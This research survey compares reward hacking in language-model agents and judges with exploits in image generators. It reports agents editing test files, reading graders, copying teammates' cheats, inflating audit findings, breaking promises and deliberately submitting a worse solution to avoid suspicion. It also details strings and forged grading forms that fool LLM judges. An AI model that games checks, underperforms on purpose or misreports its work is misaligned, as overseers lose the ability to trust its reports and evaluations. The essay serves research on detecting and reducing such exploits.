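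They also retrained a judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 new ones. For each new example, they had GPT-4o-mini attempt a problem, kept only the first sentence of its attempt and labelled it wrong. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none of them was in the training data, and this smaller judge still agreed closely with people on real answers. However, the result covers only a fixed list of responses, not new exploits found by searching against the retrained judge, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images.

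*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) reports acceptance rates on 471 mathematics problems for several judges, including two released that year.

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |
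| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4% at most | 0.4% at most |

Qwen3.6 resists the phrase but not the bracket. The best judge in the older group is also the smallest. R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of the DeepSeek model below it, fine-tuned for grading. It is more accurate than that model on real answers (97.9% vs. 93.3%) but accepts both strings far more often. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time even though its instructions left out the question. So leaving out the question isn't a reliable fix, and acceptance rates seem to vary a lot with the problems and the wording of the instructions.

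A high acceptance rate does not mean that training will find the flaw. Lyu and colleagues multiply it by how often the model produces the string before training starts:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × acceptance rate.

In one experiment, researchers planted 14 patterns at different rates in a small language model's training data, then trained the model against seven judges. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. In the 12 main runs where training exploited a pattern, the pattern with the highest exposure always came first, while the one with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

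Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training used GRPO, in which the effect of a reward depends on how many other responses to the same problem the judge accepts. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. On a problem the model cannot solve, an accepted "{" may be the only rewarded response in its group, so it has a large effect on the model.

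### Is there a text version of FID?

In the usual chatbot benchmarks, a judge scores each answer separately or compares it with one other answer, whereas FID compares summary statistics of two collections. Metrics that compare whole collections of text in a feature space exist, but chatbot developers seldom compete on them.

The nearest case in text is an older metric, ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports that researchers who trained a model on ROUGE in 2017 got summaries that scored well but were barely readable. Like FID, ROUGE reduces the material to a few statistics, which a program can match without matching the quality. But ROUGE is a fixed formula with no trained network, and it compares individual texts rather than sets of them. The ROUGE case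 should therefore not count as confirming the prediction about statistic matching, which has hardly been tested in text.

ROUGE and similar metrics also became less useful as tasks changed. RAND writes that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended work graded against a rubric, and that the language models now used to judge such work are biased and often disagree with experts.

### Length, formatting and flattery

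Text judges can overvalue length in roughly the way image judges overvalue saturation. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the judge could learn that longer is always better, just as a straight line fitted to people's liking for saturated photographs implies that more saturation is always better. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model trained with a judge based on Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

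In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but overoptimisation remained and may have got worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept extremely long wrong answers, which misleads the model in training.

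The evidence on formatting is mostly indirect. Some benchmarks now adjust their scores for style as well as length, because their judges favoured certain styles regardless of content.

Flattery fits the pattern less exactly, because people may like a friendly tone in moderation, but agreeing with a user's mistake is a fault in any amount. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are assertive, long or sycophantic. Raters who hold a mistaken belief cannot mark down an answer for repeating it, so flattery succeeds partly because raters miss the error, and a judge trained on their choices can learn to miss it too.

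### Answers written for the judge

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" and entered them in three popular benchmarks, all of which used a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as the judge. A null model returns the same text for every question, and a person would see at once that the text doesn't answer any of them.

Texts that contained self-praise or instructions to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zheng and colleagues succeeded with a text laid out like the judge's own grading form, with a forged question and forged empty answers. The judge apparently treated the forged parts as the real ones and, with two equally blank answers to compare, defaulted to the first. They designed the text to account for the benchmark's usual precaution of swapping the order of the answers. They then added a string of symbols, which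 they found by random search on public questions from outside the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best verified real model | Handwritten constant text | With optimised symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

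The length correction was introduced to counter the exploit of writing long answers, but it made cheating with a constant text more successful, because that text is short and the correction favours short answers.

A language model used as a judge receives its grading instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so an answer can interfere with the instructions. This is a stronger version of what players did in paint.wtf, where an entry with the prompt written out ranked high but did not come first. CLIP, which judged those entries, treats written words only as evidence of what a picture shows.

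Zheng and colleagues set out to cheat, but ordinary training can also lead a model to rely on messages to the judge once it produces them often enough. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted an unsupported claim of proof on 90% of problems, a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer on 61%, and a fake system notice on 30%. They planted the claim about algorithms in 2% of one model's training examples and the claim of proof in 1%. The model learned to exploit the claim about algorithms first, although the judge accepted it less often, because the model made that claim more often.

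Blocking a known message by rule did little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first exploited pattern blocked, exploitation of a different pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later. Better judges help more. Qwen3.6 accepted the fake system notice on 0.6% of problems, and Qwen3.8 and xVerify almost never accepted any message of this kind. But in those tests the judges compared an answer with a reference solution, so the results do not show whether a forged grading form would still mislead current models when they compare two answers.

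### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues studied whether training could exploit blind spots in people as well as in learned judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct.

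For the stories, the reward came from a preference model, either a general one or one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reasonably approximated how people checked programs, since students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows the change in how often people approved the model's answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

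| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general judge | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised judge | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The students did not seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read.

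The story results are much weaker than they look. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the judges had received only the question, the two options and the argument, never the story. The model being trained was given stories cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable.

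Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general judge and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they withheld the story, as in the original study, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or the added reasoning therefore seems to have mattered too. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with people.

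The original story experiment can still serve as an example of a blind spot, though an artificial one. A judge without the story could not penalise a wrong answer, and training improved the argument, which the judge could assess. But developers would normally give the judge the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not had the full story either. They reply that those judges could check the arguments against other sources of information.

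The programming result is better supported, because the reward did resemble how the students checked programs. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may also have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, noting that deployed systems optimised on their users' feedback have already learned to mislead people.

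### Models that grade their own work

A language model can also judge its own text, and it may then miss the same flaws that it missed while writing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, so their work still had flaws for a judge to catch.

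*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a flaw in an earlier round of the same project. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A judge with the same misunderstanding would probably have approved the write-up.

### Where text differs from images

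Text has no exact equivalent of the photograph that looks like a school bus to people but is labeled an ostrich by a classifier. A program can shift every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see, but a search over text must replace whole tokens, which is why Zheng and colleagues used random search. These changes are visible, so off-distribution inputs and messages to the judge are easier to spot in text than in images, provided someone reads the outputs.

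Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that already writes sensible answers, and it can reward only what that model produces. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting model matched any of the 14 patterns. In the runs without planted examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. This protection is weaker when an exploit resembles normal writing. The run in which Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem may have collapsed because ordinary solutions often begin with phrases like "Thought process:", so the model only had to stop early. Long answers are even more common than these openings.

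Starting with a larger model did not make overoptimisation worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for systems able to manipulate a judge deliberately.

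The most useful difference between text and pictures is that some text answers can be checked without a learned judge. Lyu and colleagues used a program to compare final answers with the known solutions. It agreed with a person on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Programs can check a few things in pictures, such as the number of objects, but they usually need a trained detector to do so.

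Checks also miss some errors, as the two simplest tests for a program showed, and they can't determine whether advice is wise or an essay is interesting. Developers still depend on people or learned judges to evaluate that kind of writing.

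## How far the image record predicts the behaviour of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The argument that agents will exploit their judges as image generators did has four premises:

1. Developers train agents on scores from fallible judges.
2. The training is strong enough to find the judges' errors.
3. The exploits take the same forms as in images.
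4. No cheap remedy removes them.

The first two are enough to predict that exploits will occur. Predicting what they will look like also requires the third, and predicting that they will last requires the fourth.

### Learned judges and written tests

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes two ways of scoring a language model's answers during training. In one, a reward model or another language model scores them. In the other, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks them, for example by running tests on the model's code.

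Learned judges and written tests fail in different ways. A learned judge has unintended errors scattered across more possible inputs than anyone could check. A written test usually has a few specific faults, such as a missing case or a wrong expected answer, which a programmer can correct after finding them. The image record is mostly about learned judges, so an agent cheating on a written test is only weak evidence that the record predicts how agents behave.

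Learned judges of agents' work are fallible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. With the same instructions, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

The same project ran into two kinds of cheating. Some agents found files left over from earlier evaluations and read the answers, which would have worked even with a perfect judge. In the other case, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score found that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it made the agent open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The paragraph was there to influence the judge, like the prompts that players wrote out in paint.wtf.

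It can be hard to tell whether an agent has exploited a judge's errors or a real gap in the rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model proposed plans within simulated systems of rules, and a simulator interpreted and scored the plans. The researchers then showed the model 441 pairs of its plans and asked which plan in each pair the simulator would score higher. The model couldn't reliably tell, which the researchers take as evidence that it had not simply learned the simulator's preferences.

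This is weak evidence, because training can reinforce an exploit that the model cannot identify. Nothing suggests, for example, that the generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas" could have predicted how LLaVA would judge its output. A better reason to trust the result is that human annotators accepted the simulator's interpretation of a plan in 115 of 128 judgments.

### Whether training reaches the errors

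Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. Pretraining a model called Beam used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then used 10,500 chips for four weeks, about 1.7 times as much chip time, and produced over 100 million attempts at tasks.

With so many attempts, Beam could find rare exploits. In the small experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge when a pattern could earn about 300 rewards over a run. If one in 100,000 of Beam's attempts contained a pattern that a judge accepted half the time, the pattern would earn about 500 rewards. But those rewards would be spread over far larger batches and many kinds of task, so they might have little effect. The amount of computing power used in training also doesn't measure how far a model moves from its starting point,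 and much of that power goes into generating the attempts.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, among judges from one model family, models learn to exploit the weaker ones faster during training. Some of the exploits also fooled a judge from another family, but those found against the smallest judge hardly did.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the clearest cases of an agent exploiting a learned judge. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried a score for how concerning the findings were, then a yes-or-no reward on models with a behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

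The second premise therefore holds in at least some cases, and it did so in a small training project rather than a frontier-scale run. It is harder to say how often it holds in commercial training, because developers rarely publish what their judges rewarded by mistake.

### The dispute over faces

An argument began in 2022 over whether image generators are a good model for agents at all. Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, was responding to the claim that human values are fragile, so that a machine that learned them slightly wrong could produce a terrible future. She pointed out that one could call faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces do not leave out the nose.

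Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein also published a reply to Grace, and other people discussed the question of faces in online comments.

Some commenters defended Grace by pointing out that nobody maximises anything when using a face generator. The user draws a random input and the network turns it into a face. One commenter set all the inputs of StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2, to zero, where their probability density is highest. The result was an ordinary human face.

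An opponent answered that the most likely output is not the one a judge scores highest. The most likely essay under a language model may be a single word, or one word repeated, so someone who wants an excellent essay needs a measure of quality that stays accurate when a program searches for the highest score.

The image record supports Grace's view of imitation and Soares's view of maximisation. StyleGAN2, which was trained to imitate photographs, produced mostly convincing faces, and moving its inputs towards their average made the faces cleaner still. When Machado, Correia and Romero instead evolved images to score highly on a face detector, few of their runs produced anything that looked like a face. Their detector was crude by modern standards, but unconstrained searches for images that CLIP scored highly also produced noise.

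These results are compatible, because a network can contain a lot of information about faces and still give its highest score to something else. Fort and Whitaker's search found a recognisable volcano using the same CLIP models for which plain gradient ascent produces high-scoring noise.

Pretraining teaches an agent's language model to imitate human text, and reinforcement learning then pushes it towards high scores. This combination of imitation and maximisation is closer to a guided diffusion model than to either side's example. One commenter who favoured Grace's analogy proposed that agents could plan in the same way, with one network generating realistic plans and another steering them towards good ones. The commenter acknowledged that stronger steering in existing planners of this type produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

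An opponent objected that such a system stays realistic by keeping close to the ordinary. This matters little for faces, which are common in photographs, but a great deal for tasks that nobody has done before. The opponent predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then guided by a face classifier, would produce nightmarish faces or none at all. The closest evidence in the image record is that BigGAN-based searches failed on prompts unlike the generator's training data. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it directly.

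Others thought the analogy did not address their concern. They had always expected a capable AI to learn what people value, but doubted that it would act on that knowledge. Experiments on image generators can't settle this, since a generator does not choose between what the learned metric rewards and what its developers want.

### Familiar forms and new ones

Several exploits by language models closely resemble the image patterns. Rosu and Wang's auditor exaggerated its findings. Alarming findings are often a sign of a good audit, just as vivid colour is often a sign of a good photograph, and training pushed both too far. The auditor also drew unsupported conclusions, which resemble the result of a blind spot because the reward did not penalise missing evidence.

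*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project that trained a small Qwen model using its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. In one, the model learned to announce that its answer was "a full Band 10/10", which is an example of a signal to the judge. In another, it produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, which is close to an off-distribution input.

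*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models learned to copy text to score better on automatic metrics, which is the closest parallel to statistic matching in image models. In some cases a hidden shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so good results on a held-out test did not rule out an exploit.

The third premise is therefore partly true. But agents can also change the thing that scores them, reason about what it rewards, and copy one another, which image generators did not do.

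### Changing or reading the scorer

An image generator outputs only an image, so it can't open the file that contains the model scoring it. But a coding agent often works on the same computer as its tests. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, some models changed an exposed score field in their environment.

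Agents can also look for the answers to their tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts at some tasks. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

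When an agent edits the tests used to grade it, the failure is one of access control as much as of judgment, so a more accurate judge would not prevent it. Moving the tests to a separate computer would stop the edits, but no such barrier keeps an image generator from making pictures that its judge scores too highly.

### Reasoning about what the grader rewards

Language models are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning, so they can guess what will earn a reward, even in an unfamiliar task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

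They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

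gap = logit(rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it),

where logit(p) = ln( p/(1 − p) ). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposition matters, because a model told only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too.

The method was tested on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the party each version was trained to please, but for the version trained to please users, its results slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

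Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

They also tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, and the gaps are calculated from these rates.

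| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model broke promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents had not taught it to do this. It mostly stopped when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The result was similar in a test where the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

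Results from Redwood's two test-editing models help link cheating on written tests to catering to learned judges. The average shift towards the grader's preferred code style was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 in the other, up from 2. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had apparently made the models more likely to match a grader's preferences in general, including preferences unrelated to the cheating.

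Evidence for the rise during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect but did not find it. The model was Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous for this reason.

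*Physics of RL* tries to explain when reward-seeking should appear, using a toy model in which more diverse training makes it more likely. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Training can reinforce each trick on only one kind of task, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader rewards" on all of them. The general strategy could therefore prevail even if it started out much rarer than any single trick. If real training behaves like the toy model, adding more kinds of task could reduce narrow exploits and encourage reward-seeking at the same time, which nothing in the image record would have suggested.

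*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test whether varied training encourages reward-seeking.

A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that following them will score well. This kind of exploit would come from the model's mistake about a judge that might itself be accurate.

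### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that share their work can learn an exploit from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong expected answer among its tests, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test.

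Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it saw:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any work had been shared | 33% |
| Shared record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

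The 33% is higher than the rate for lone agents mainly because teams were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents the same instruction, 44% cheated. Agents therefore seem to treat an accepted cheat partly as permission. It also shows them how to cheat, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let each agent see the work of six neighbours, with none of it marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

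Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

The faulty scorer in these experiments was a written test. The AI reviewer, a learned judge, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the results show no weakness in learned judges. But they show that an accurate judge isn't enough if other agents can still read the work it rejects. In image research, human teams copied each other by building on whichever published design had the best FID. That took months, while agents can copy a cheat in the next round of work.

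### Whether a cheap remedy exists

The fourth premise is the weakest. In image generation, KL penalties, extra judges and retraining each reduced some exploits, but they usually had drawbacks or worked only until a search found new exploits. Some changes to how agents are scored have worked better.

Rosu and Wang switched to a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing to find in half of the training. The auditor almost never raised false alarms, and its quality score reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although training did not reward realism separately, which makes it less likely that the higher quality score came from another exploit. This remedy required models known to be harmless, and many tasks have no equivalent.

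Penalising exploits that a monitor detects risks rewarding exploits that it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, store what the model learns from detected exploits in a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. In their experiments, this could also remove exploits that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

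Some exploits have easy remedies, so the premise is true only in a weaker form, which is that no easy remedy has worked across many tasks and long training against a capable model. Delay could make exploits harder to fix, since *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* finds that some shortcuts become more difficult to remove once a model has learned them.

### Predictions that could fail

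The image record mostly concerns learned judges that stay fixed while a program optimises their scores, so it supports predictions about agents trained against such judges. It offers little basis for predicting how often agents will edit tests, reason about graders or copy each other.

| Prediction | Basis in images | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a fixed learned judge and no limit on drift, the score will keep rising after experts start to prefer the agent's earlier work. | Long training on the LAION aesthetic predictor | In several long runs, experts who do not know which version they are rating prefer the later one until the score levels off. |
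| The first exploits will exaggerate something the agent already does, such as making confident claims. | Fine-tuned generators became glossy or oversaturated | Most first exploits are things the starting model almost never did. |
| A held-out judge that shares the training judge's pretraining will miss more exploits than one that learned differently. | ResNet-50 missed most of the FID exploit that CLIP's features exposed | Both judges catch about the same share. |
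| Training on people's general preferences will leave defects that those people tend to overlook. | Deformed objects in all four Janus-Pro runs | Reviewers searching for errors find as few as after training on a judge that checks for those errors. |
| Retraining a judge on known exploits will delay new ones without ending them. | Evolved digits still fooled the fifteenth retrained network | New searches, at least as long as the first, find no exploit of the retrained judge. |

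The least secure prediction is that exploits will begin with familiar behaviour. It assumes that training can only reinforce what a model already produces by chance. A model that infers what its grader rewards could go straight to an exploit it has never tried.
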